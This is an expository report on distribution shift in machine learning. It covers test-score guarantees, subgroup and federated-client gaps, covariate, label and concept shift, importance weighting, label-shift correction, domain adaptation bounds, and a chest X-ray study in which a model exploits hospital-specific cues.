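# Distribution shift in deployed machine learning models: subgroup performance gaps and federated clients that differ from the average

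## Why supervised learning assumes that training and deployment data match

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution, which produced the examples a machine learning model learned from, and the deployment distribution, which produces the examples it receives in use. This difference usually lowers accuracy, and usually more for some people than for others. A model that flags disease on X-rays may work well at one hospital and badly at the next. A phone keyboard may predict the next word well for most of its users and poorly for a minority who write differently. In both cases, the population consists of groups, each with its own data distribution.

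Developers usually build and test a model on the assumption that its training and deployment data come from the same distribution. They cannot observe in advance how well the model will perform in deployment, and this assumption lets them estimate it from the data they have.

### Risk and its estimate

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that come with the right answer. For a model that checks chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, the input $X$ is the image, and the label $Y$ is +1 if the patient has pneumonia and −1 otherwise. A joint distribution $P$ over pairs $(X, Y)$ describes how common each kind of image is in the population and how often pneumonia goes with it. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, put no restriction on the shape of $P$ and do not require the image to determine the label. Radiologists mislabel some images, and two patients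 can have near-identical X-rays when only one is ill. In both cases, the quantity that matters is the conditional probability of a positive label, $\eta(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$.

The model is a function $f$ from images to labels. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each answer; the simplest, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss on a stated distribution:

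$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

With the 0–1 loss, risk is the error rate over the whole population, and accuracy is one minus the risk. The Bayes-optimal predictor returns $\eta(x)$, and predicting pneumonia whenever $\eta(x)$ is at least 0.5 gives the lowest error rate that any model can reach from these inputs. If 70% of the patients with a certain kind of shadow have pneumonia, even the best possible rule errs on 30% of them.

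Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can compute the risk. Developers have a sample of $n$ training examples, and the natural substitute is the average loss on those:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(X_i),Y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model with the lowest value of this average. For a model fixed in advance, the law of large numbers guarantees that the average over many independent draws converges to the expected value. That guarantee no longer applies when the model is chosen using the same data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give a small example of this failure. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is −1 below one half and +1 from there up. A classifier that stores every training example with its label and answers +1 to anything else has zero training error, but its risk is one half, the same as guessing.

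This is why developers split their data. They fit candidate models on a training set, compare them on a validation set to settle choices such as the learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the model), and test the best one on data used in neither step. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

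### What the test score guarantees

The law of large numbers applies again on the test set, because the model was fixed before anyone looked at those examples. Suppose the test images are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), so that each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Then the test error is an average of $n$ independent losses, each 0 or 1, and its expected value is the risk. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, bounds how far such an average can stray:

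$$P\big(|R_{\text{emp}}(f) - R(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To get a margin with 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.689}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.0136$$

With 10,000 independent test images, measured accuracy differs from true accuracy by more than about 1.4 points in at most one test set in twenty. If the X-ray model scores 92%, that margin gives a range of 90.6% to 93.4% for its true accuracy. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so it is 4.3 points with 1,000 images and 9.6 points with 200.

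The bound is loose because it holds for a network of any size and for any $P$. For a model whose true accuracy is 92%, the usual normal approximation gives a tighter margin of about half a percentage point on 10,000 images. The looseness hardly matters here, though, because the errors that trouble deployed models mostly don't come from sampling.

### From test score to deployment

A hospital manager who sees "92%" and expects the model to be right for 92 of the next 100 patients is relying on an argument with four premises:

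1. The test examples are independent draws from one distribution.
2. Nobody used them to choose the model.
3. Deployment draws its examples from that same distribution.
4. The average over that distribution is what the user cares about.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives conditions for the first half of this argument, which infers the expected error on the test distribution from a test score. The test data must be i.i.d. and independent of the model, and there must be enough of them, which Hoeffding's inequality can quantify. Inferring the expected error on next month's patients also requires the other two premises.

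Independence fails more often than it may seem. von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of drug discovery, where testing a compound is expensive, so chemists label only carefully selected compounds, which are far from a random sample. In radiology, independence fails when the same patient has several scans. Suppose the 10,000 test images come from 2,000 patients with five images each, and the model is either right on all five or wrong on all five. The test set then contains only 2,000 independent observations, and the margin is 3.0 points instead of 1.4.

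Test scores are less reliable when developers use the test set to choose the model. If they fix 30 candidates beforehand and score them all on the same 10,000 images, the chance that at least one score is badly off can be up to 30 times as large as for a single model, and the margin of error that covers every score grows from 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points. This effect is small, but the problem gets worse when each new candidate depends on earlier scores. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes an extreme case in which someone generates many models that guess at random, keeps those that beat 50% on the test set, and lets them vote. With enough models, the vote scores well on that test set but is still no better than chance on new data. To address this problem, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed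 an algorithm that lets analysts reuse a test set many times without overfitting to it.

In practice, choosing a model by its test score seems to inflate accuracy only slightly. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks. In every run they picked the best of 30 training configurations twice, once by validation score and once by test score. Picking by test score inflated accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but for 20 of the 24 pairs of model and benchmark in their main comparison, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was exactly zero in 48% of runs. Rankings of the models barely changed. A research community tries far more than 30 configurations over ten years, so this result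 alone doesn't show that long-lived benchmarks are still reliable. For those, the paper cites researchers who built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and the larger photograph collection ImageNet. Accuracy dropped by 3–15% and 11–14% respectively, and most of the drop came from distribution shift rather than reuse of the old test sets, even though the researchers had followed the original collection process to reproduce the distribution.

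Distribution shift violates the third premise, that deployment data come from the same distribution as the test set. Collecting more test data from the original source does not fix this. A million test images from one hospital narrow the margin of error to 0.14 points for accuracy at that hospital, but the model could still be ten points less accurate at the next one.

A subgroup gap, a difference in performance between one group and another, causes trouble even where deployment matches the test set perfectly. Suppose 90% of the images come from hospital A, where the model is 95% accurate, and 10% from hospital B, where it is 75% accurate. The overall accuracy is 93%, and that figure is correct. It is also insufficient for anyone at hospital B. So the fourth premise, that the average is what the user cares about, can fail while the other three hold. (It can fail for reasons unrelated to groups,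 too: the 0–1 loss counts a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad, and few doctors would.)

### A population as a mixture of groups

The two-hospital example has a general form. Let $g$ stand for a group, $P_g$ for its data distribution, and $q_g$ for its share of the population, with the shares adding up to 1. Then

$$P = \sum_g q_g P_g \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(f) = \sum_g q_g R_g(f)$$

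where $R_g(f)$ is the model's risk on group $g$ alone. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, use this notation with one set of weights for training and another for testing. Their groups, which they call domains, include 5 hospitals that supplied tissue slides, 16 demographic categories that online comments mention, and 2,586 individual writers of product reviews. If the group distributions stay fixed and only the weights move, the change in risk is

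$$R_{\text{deploy}}(f) - R_{\text{train}}(f) = \sum_g \left(q_g^{\text{deploy}} - q_g^{\text{train}}\right) R_g(f)$$

Both of this report's problems appear in that line. If the model has the same risk on every group, the sum is zero and changing the weights does not affect overall risk. If the risks differ, a change in weights can make overall performance worse, by an amount that depends on which groups gain weight. If hospital B grows from 10% of patients to 50%, overall accuracy falls from 93% to 85%, even though the model and the kinds of patients at each hospital are unchanged. If the model is used only at hospital B, accuracy is 75%.

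When every group in deployment was also present in training and only the proportions differ, the change is a subpopulation shift. When the deployment groups had zero weight in training, the task is domain generalisation, and the equation is much less reassuring because the deployment risk depends on groups for which the developers have no examples. In the WILDS tumour-detection task, for example, the model trains on slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another.

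Federated learning fits the same notation. It trains one model across many devices or institutions, called clients, whose raw data stay where they are. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, treat the clients themselves as random draws from a "meta-distribution" $\mathcal{P}$. Each client $c$ then has its own local distribution $\mathcal{D}_c$, and the aim is to find model parameters $w$ that minimise

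$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[\rho_c\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{D}_c}[f(w;\xi)]\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is a single example, $f(w;\xi)$ is the loss on it, and $\rho_c$ is a weight that the designer chooses. For a finite set of clients, this is again the sum over groups, with the local distribution $\mathcal{D}_c$ in place of $P_g$. The share $q_g$ is the client's probability times its weight, rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. Setting $\rho_c = 1$ makes every client count equally. Setting it in proportion to the client's data makes a phone with 10,000 messages count a hundred times as much as a phone with 100. The designer's choice of weight therefore partly determines "the average" in the fourth premise. As in the hospital case, many clients never take part in training, so their weight there is zero.

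The notation has two limits. First, each example must belong to exactly one group. A patient can be over 70, female and on a particular ward, so we have to define a group for each combination of overlapping categories. Second, each $P_g$ is fixed. If hospital A buys a new scanner, its distribution changes, and the mixture can represent this only if we count the hospital before and after the purchase as two groups. Koh and colleagues similarly define groups of satellite images by both region and year. Finer groups also leave fewer test examples in each. A group that makes up 2% of a 10,000-image test set has 200 images, and the margin on its accuracy is the 9.6 points worked out above.

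### Where the assumption comes from and why people make it

According to von Luxburg and Schölkopf, statistical learning theory began in Russia in the 1960s and became popular in the 1990s with the success of the support vector machine algorithm. Its standard setting assumes that a single, unchanging distribution produces all the data. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of label to input stays the same. He proposed giving more weight to training examples whose inputs are common at test time. A 2006 workshop at NIPS, a machine learning conference, led to the 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Its editors, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, observed that textbook methods still assumed identical training and test distributions, although the two probably differ in any analysis of real-world data.

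Textbooks kept the assumption that training and deployment data match, though almost everyone knew it to be false, mostly because some assumption has to link the two. For example, a hospital's records system might use +1 for healthy and −1 for pneumonia, the reverse of the usual code. A model that is 95% accurate under the usual code would be 5% accurate there. The training data are the same whether the model is meant for this hospital or an ordinary one, and no learning algorithm can do well at both, because a model's accuracies under the two codes always add up to 100%. Without some link between the two distributions, training data carry no information about deployment. Identical distributions are the simplest link, and the one under which empirical risk minimization (ERM) makes obvious sense.

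Developers can sometimes rely on a weaker assumption than a full match between training and deployment data. Covariate, label and concept shift differ in which part of $P$ they allow to change, and knowing that one part has stayed the same can help a developer. But some plausible assumptions are too weak. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews impossibility theorems for the setting where a developer has labelled training data but only unlabelled deployment data. Learning can fail in this setting even if the relation of label to input is the same in both places and some single model in the class under consideration does well on both. The two input distributions must also be close, by a measure that depends on the class of models. Otherwise the deployment images may lie where the training set has no examples, and the labelled data cannot distinguish the model that works there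 from others that fit the training set equally well.

Whether a link holds depends on the hospitals and patients, so it cannot be determined from the training set alone. In his chapter of the 2009 book, David Corfield connects this to an old problem in the philosophy of science, which is when past experience justifies expectations about the future or about a different place. Philosophers who tried to solve it with logic and probability found that they also needed background knowledge. Corfield particularly stresses knowledge of causal mechanisms robust enough to operate in both settings.

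## The kinds of distribution shift

The usual definitions of covariate, label and concept shift come from two ways of writing one joint distribution of inputs and labels, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets side by side:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

The version with $P(X)$ describes how common each input is and how often each label occurs with it, while the version with $P(Y)$ describes how common each label is and what the inputs with that label look like.

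| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ | A clinic starts to see older patients, but a patient of a given age is as likely to be ill as before |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X\mid Y)$ | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter but looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | $P(Y\mid X)$ and $P(X\mid Y)$ | Neither conditional | A hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia |

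Label shift nearly always changes $P(Y\mid X)$ as well, because the same cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic. The table therefore reserves "concept shift" for cases where both conditionals change, following *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the term more narrowly, as a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ while $P(X)$ stays fixed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use only two categories, changes in $X$ and changes in $Y\mid X$, so a label shift usually involves both.

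Which assumption is plausible depends partly on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption in the first case. Label shift suits the second, and diagnosis is the standard example because diseases cause symptoms. Neither assumption holds when an unobserved variable affects both input and label, according to *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018). The likely shift also depends on the kind of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) describes input shifts as the common kind in computer vision, where people label different images consistently. In tabular data, changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ are common because the tables leave out variables that matter.

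### A label shift worked through

Suppose a diagnostic test has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of ill people) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of healthy people). The input $X$ is the test result and the label $Y$ is whether the person is ill, so both figures describe $P(X\mid Y)$, and a label shift does not change them.

In a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, 1,000 patients include 100 ill people, of whom 90 test positive, and 900 healthy people, of whom 90 also test positive. The positive predictive value, which is the share of positives who are ill, is 90 out of 180, or 50%. In general screening, where 1% of people are ill, the same test is positive for 9 of the 10 ill people in every 1,000 and for 99 of the 990 healthy people. The positive predictive value falls to 9 out of 108, or 8.3%.

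The test's accuracy is 90% in both places, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would not notice the shift. But a positive result that used to be correct half the time is now wrong eleven times out of twelve. A rule that labels everyone negative would now be 99% accurate.

Bayes' rule gives the correction. If prevalence moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the probability $\eta(x)$ of a positive label moves to $\eta'(x)$, where

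$$\frac{\eta'(x)}{1-\eta'(x)} = \frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here the odds of illness before testing fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. The odds after a positive result fall by the same factor, from 1:1 to 1:11, which again gives a probability of 8.3%. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct a model's probabilities this way without retraining it.

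### How shifts between groups fit in

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups that were present in training, whereas domain generalisation concerns groups that were not. This classification is separate from the one above, because a change in group proportions can produce any of those three shifts, depending on how the groups differ.

If two hospitals see different kinds of X-ray, but patients with the same X-ray are equally likely to have pneumonia at both, changing the share of patients from each hospital produces covariate shift. If the hospitals differ only in how common pneumonia is, the same change produces label shift. If patients with the same X-ray are more likely to have pneumonia at one hospital than at the other, the change can produce concept shift. For example, suppose both hospitals see a certain shadow equally often, and 80% of patients who have it at hospital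 A have pneumonia, against 40% at hospital B. When A supplies 90% of patients, 76% of patients with the shadow have pneumonia. When A supplies half of patients, 60% do, even though nothing has changed inside either hospital.

A new hospital can differ from the training hospitals in any of these ways too. Under subpopulation shift, the developer has at least some labelled images from each hospital, but in domain generalisation the developer has none from the new hospital.

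### Hard cases

The type of a shift also depends on which inputs the model receives. Cai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts employment from census data, which is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They list unrecorded factors among the causes of a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. As an invented example, suppose that in both states 80% of 62-year-olds with a degree have a job, as do 30% of those without one, but 20% have a degree in West Virginia and 50% in Maryland. For a model that receives only age, this is concept shift, because the share of 62-year-olds with a job is 40% in West Virginia and 55% in Maryland. The model learns to predict "not employed", which is right 60% of the time in West Virginia and 45% in Maryland. If the model also receives education, $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in both states and only a covariate shift remains.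 The model then predicts a job for graduates and none for the rest, and its accuracy is 72% in West Virginia and 75% in Maryland.

Missing values can have the same effect. If a hospital's software stores an unmeasured blood value as zero, a zero can mean that the value was low or that nobody measured it, so what a zero indicates about a patient changes when staff order the test less often. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) proves that adding an indicator for whether each value is present turns this into covariate shift, if missingness is random or depends only on inputs that are always recorded.

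A developer could apply this remedy by adding the hospital's name to the inputs. As long as each hospital's own distribution stays fixed, any change in the hospitals' shares of the data is then a covariate shift by construction. A new hospital would also count as a covariate shift, but its name would not help the model because no training example includes it. Chen and Xia (2026) make a related point formally in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. If an input never occurs in training, the training distribution does not determine $P(Y\mid X)$ there, so there is no fact about whether the concept has shifted at that input.

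Some covariate shifts are harmless. If a model is right on every input it could receive, changing how often each one occurs does not make it less accurate. Training may also be unaffected if the family of models includes the true $P(Y\mid X)$. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof and credits the original analysis to Shimodaira. With log loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the actual label, the true conditional probabilities minimise the expected loss at each input separately, so the same parameters are best for any mix of inputs. When a straight line is fitted to a curve, however, the best line depends on where along the curve most of the data lie.

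Even a Bayes-optimal predictor can lose accuracy under covariate shift. Suppose it correctly classifies 98% of clear images and 70% of ambiguous ones. If the share of ambiguous images rises from 10% to 40%, its accuracy falls from 95.2% to 86.8%, and retraining on the same inputs cannot recover the loss.

The border between subpopulation shift and domain generalisation is also blurry. Koh and colleagues note that a deployment group may appear only very rarely in training. Suppose hospital B makes up 0.01% of the training distribution. A sample of 10,000 images contains one from B on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. Formally this is subpopulation shift, but a developer with no images from B is in the same position as one who faces a new hospital. The number of examples from each group is more informative here than the name of the shift. Some datasets, such as the WILDS satellite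 task, combine both kinds of shift. Its test images come from later years than the training images but from the same regions of the world.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, a developer can estimate deployment risk from labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data. Shimodaira's method sets the weight of each training example to the ratio of its input's density in deployment to its density in training:

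$$R_{\text{deploy}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big], \qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Suppose 80% of training X-rays are sharp and 20% are blurred, and in deployment 40% are sharp and 60% are blurred. The weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a sharp image and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for a blurred one. If the model errs on 5% of sharp images and 25% of blurred ones, its unweighted error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. The weighted error is 0.8 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 3 × 25% = 17%, which is the error in deployment. The developer can also use these weights in training, by picking the model with the lowest weighted loss instead of the lowest unweighted average.

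Importance weighting works only if every input that can occur in deployment could also occur in training, a condition called overlap. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons. Reweighting the photographs doesn't help because the training data contains no cartoons. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that without overlap, estimating deployment risk consistently requires further assumptions.

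The other failure comes from a few huge weights. Suppose hospital B supplies 0.1% of training images and half of deployment images, and the model's inputs include the hospital. In a sample of 10,000 training images, about 10 come from B and have a weight of 500 each, while the other 9,990 have weights of about 0.5. Each mistake on an image from B adds five percentage points to the estimated error, so the estimate depends mostly on which ten images from B are in the sample.

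A common summary of this loss is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally noisy estimate. In the sharp-and-blurred example, 1,000 images have an effective sample size of 500. In the hospital B example, 10,000 images have an effective sample size of about 40.

*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that the standard guarantees for importance weighting require the average squared weight to be finite, which is often not true in real problems. For example, if a measurement follows a bell curve with the same mean in training and deployment, that average is infinite when the deployment variance is at least twice the training variance. Lipton and colleagues suggest that a developer may prefer the biased answer from unweighted training to an unbiased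 one that varies wildly from sample to sample. Importance weighting is still widely used, though, and researchers are still working on these extreme cases. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimates for weights that have no upper limit.

### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the weight $w(y) = p_{\text{deploy}}(y)/p_{\text{train}}(y)$ depends only on the label. Estimating one weight per class is far easier than estimating one for every possible image, but the developer has no deployment labels to count and so can't measure $p_{\text{deploy}}(y)$ directly.

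Counting the model's predictions instead gives the wrong answer. In the screening example, 10.8% of people test positive but only 1% are ill. Yet the test's error rates are known from training, and label shift leaves them unchanged. If $\pi'$ is the new prevalence, the share of positive results must be

$$0.9\,\pi' + 0.1\,(1-\pi') = 0.1 + 0.8\,\pi'$$

Setting this equal to 0.108 gives $\pi' = 0.008/0.8 = 1\%$. Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of classes. They write $C$ for the confusion matrix, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of held-out training examples that the model puts in class $i$ and that really belong to class $j$. They write $\mu$ for the share of deployment examples that the model puts in each class. Then $\mu = Cw$, so

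$$w = C^{-1}\mu$$

For the screening test, this gives a weight of 0.1 for ill people and 1.1 for healthy ones. Multiplying these weights by the training shares of 10% and 90% gives 1% and 99%. The developer can then retrain the model using the weights. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues found that epidemiologists had used such an estimator in 1966.

The method assumes that the shift is a label shift, that every class in deployment occurs in training, and that $C$ is invertible. The model can be inaccurate or biased, but a weak model makes the estimate noisy. With the 90% test, an error of one percentage point in the share of positive results shifts the estimated prevalence by 1.25 points. With a test that has 60% sensitivity and specificity, the same error shifts it by 5 points. At 50%, the test is no better than chance, so $C$ has no inverse and the method can't estimate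 prevalence.

Sampling noise can also produce impossible estimates. If only 9% of a small screening sample tests positive, the estimated prevalence is −1.25%. Training with a negative weight would favor mistakes, so Lipton and colleagues set such weights to zero. If $C$ is close to having no inverse, their algorithm leaves all weights at 1. They also suggest using the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions, or merging classes that it cannot tell apart.

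They tested the method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, resampling the classes to simulate shifts. As the amount of data grew, the estimates on the digits improved faster than those from kernel mean matching, an older technique that they could not run on more than about 8,000 examples. Because the resampling guaranteed that the label-shift assumption held, these experiments show that the estimator works under that assumption, but not how often real shifts satisfy it.

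A competing method uses the model's probabilities directly. It starts with the training prevalence, adjusts every deployment patient's probability with the odds formula above, takes the average as the new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate settles. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), this approach consistently beats confusion-matrix methods when the developer first calibrates the model, so that, for example, 70% of the cases it scores at 70% are positive. The method needs a reasonably accurate model.

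Real shifts may combine covariate shift and label shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, analyses shifts in which one follows the other, in either order. These combined shifts are harder to correct. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) shows that the data do not fully determine them without deployment labels or further assumptions.

### A bound on deployment error

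All of these corrections assume a particular kind of shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, instead bound the damage for any shift, in two-class problems with the 0–1 loss. For every model $f$ in a class of models $\mathcal{H}$,

$$R_{\text{deploy}}(f) \le R_{\text{train}}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda$$

The term $R_{\text{train}}(f)$ is the model's risk on the training distribution, which a held-out test set estimates.

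The middle term measures the distance between the input distributions by how often models in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree with each other. Any two models in the class have one disagreement rate on training inputs and another on deployment inputs. The largest difference between these rates, over all pairs of models, is half the divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$. If two models disagree on 1% of training images and 16% of deployment images, the term is at least 0.15. The term doesn't depend on labels, and developers can approximate divergences of this kind by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. With finite samples, the bound gains an extra term that shrinks as the unlabelled data grow.

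The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest value of $R_{\text{train}}(h) + R_{\text{deploy}}(h)$ that any model $h$ in the class can reach. If no model does well in both training and deployment, a good training score is little evidence of good performance in deployment. For the hospital with the reversed label code, $\lambda$ is 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

The proof compares $f$ with the best joint model $h^*$. On training data, $f$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their training errors. Their disagreement on deployment data is higher by at most half the divergence. Adding the deployment error of $h^*$ gives the bound. If the training error is 8%, half the divergence is 0.15 and $\lambda$ is 0.06, deployment error is at most 29%. It could be much lower, because the bound covers the worst case.

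A developer can measure the training error and the divergence but not $\lambda$, which depends on deployment labels. One popular family of methods reduces the divergence by training a network to produce features that look alike in training and deployment. This does not ensure that inputs that look alike have the same label. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues construct a counterexample in which the features match and the training error is low, but the model still fails in deployment.

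Other bounds replace $\lambda$ with the average difference between the two labelling rules, which has the same overlap problem. Chen and Xia use optimal transport to match training inputs with nearby deployment inputs, then compare the labels within each pair. The resulting measure of concept shift is defined even without overlap, and developers can estimate it if they have labels from both training and deployment.

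### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal concept shift

A developer can't tell from unlabelled deployment data whether the label code has been reversed. Two deployments can have the same training data and the same inputs even though one uses the usual code and the other uses the reversed code. Without deployment labels, the developer has the same information in both cases and so builds the same model, whose error is at least 50% in one of them. An alarm based only on the inputs can't detect the reversal either.

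Less extreme versions cause trouble in practice. The earlier test with 90% sensitivity and specificity was developed where 10% of patients were ill and 18% tested positive. At a new site, 10.8% test positive. Under label shift, the prevalence there is 1% and a positive result means an 8.3% chance of illness. Under covariate shift, the prevalence is about 6.5%, and the chance of illness is still 50% after a positive result and 1.2% after a negative one. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

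Lipton and colleagues offer a partial check on the label-shift assumption. If the assumption holds, training inputs weighted by the estimated $w(y)$ should resemble the deployment inputs. A large mismatch is evidence against the assumption, but a match does not confirm it, because a covariate shift could have produced the same inputs.

Assuming covariate shift rules out reversed labels, but it does not guarantee that a model will work in deployment, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In their simplest example, inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. Training uses only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and deployment uses only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. No point has two different labels, so the covariate-shift assumption holds. The points are also so finely interleaved that simple threshold models can hardly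 distinguish the two distributions. Yet the best threshold for training is wrong on almost every deployment example.

They prove that covariate shift combined with either a small divergence or a small $\lambda$ alone does not guarantee success. A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together are enough, even without the covariate-shift assumption. The proofs rely on deployment inputs that never appear in training, which they argue is realistic. When the space of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, as with images, the same input will rarely appear in both the training and deployment samples, so almost any labelling of the two samples is consistent with covariate shift.

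Importance weighting faces the same ambiguity. In another of their constructions, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, the label might be 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and 1 everywhere else. The only models available predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Plain training puts the threshold at 0.85 and gets the inputs from 0.95 to 1 wrong, for an error of 5%. Now suppose all deployment inputs fall between 0.95 and 1. If their labels are still 1, the plain model is always wrong and the weighted one is always right. If their labels have changed to 0, the results are reversed. The inputs are the same in both cases, so unlabelled data can't be used to tell whether weighting will help.

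In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that, under stronger assumptions, unlabelled deployment data can reduce the number of labelled training examples needed. But the total number needed, labelled and unlabelled, still grows without limit as the space of possible inputs gets larger.

A few labels from deployment can be more useful than any amount of unlabelled data for telling covariate shift from label shift. At the new site, where 10.8% of people test positive, doctors could follow up 30 of those who did. About 15 of them would be ill under covariate shift, and two or three under label shift.

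## How deployment changes the data

Shifts in deployment are rarely purely covariate, label or concept shifts. When a hospital buys a scanner, a database query fails or a bank changes its prices, several parts of $P(X,Y)$ can change together. Some of the mismatch between training and deployment data also predates deployment, because it comes from how developers gathered the training data.

### Selective collection of training data

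Let $S=1$ mean that an example ends up in the training set. Developers then learn from $P(X,Y\mid S=1)$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y\mid X,S=1) = P(Y\mid X)\,\frac{P(S=1\mid X,Y)}{P(S=1\mid X)}$$

Selection that depends only on the inputs makes the fraction 1 and produces covariate shift. Selection that depends only on the label produces label shift, and selection that depends on both usually produces concept shift.

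Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied the effects of pooling data from hospitals with very different patients. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH images, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients.

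The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, then tested each version on new images. They measured performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both, pooled | AUC at Indiana |
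|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals did no worse at Indiana than at the hospitals it trained on. Its AUC was 0.815 at Indiana, 0.733 on test images from NIH alone and 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone. Its AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set is a misleading baseline because the hospital an image comes from helps predict pneumonia in that set. About nine in ten of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the images without pneumonia come from NIH, so a rule that ranks patients by hospital and ignores the X-ray gets an AUC of 0.861.

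The network could learn such a rule because the images reveal which hospital they came from. A second network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. Such a rule relies on a spurious correlation, an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in deployment.

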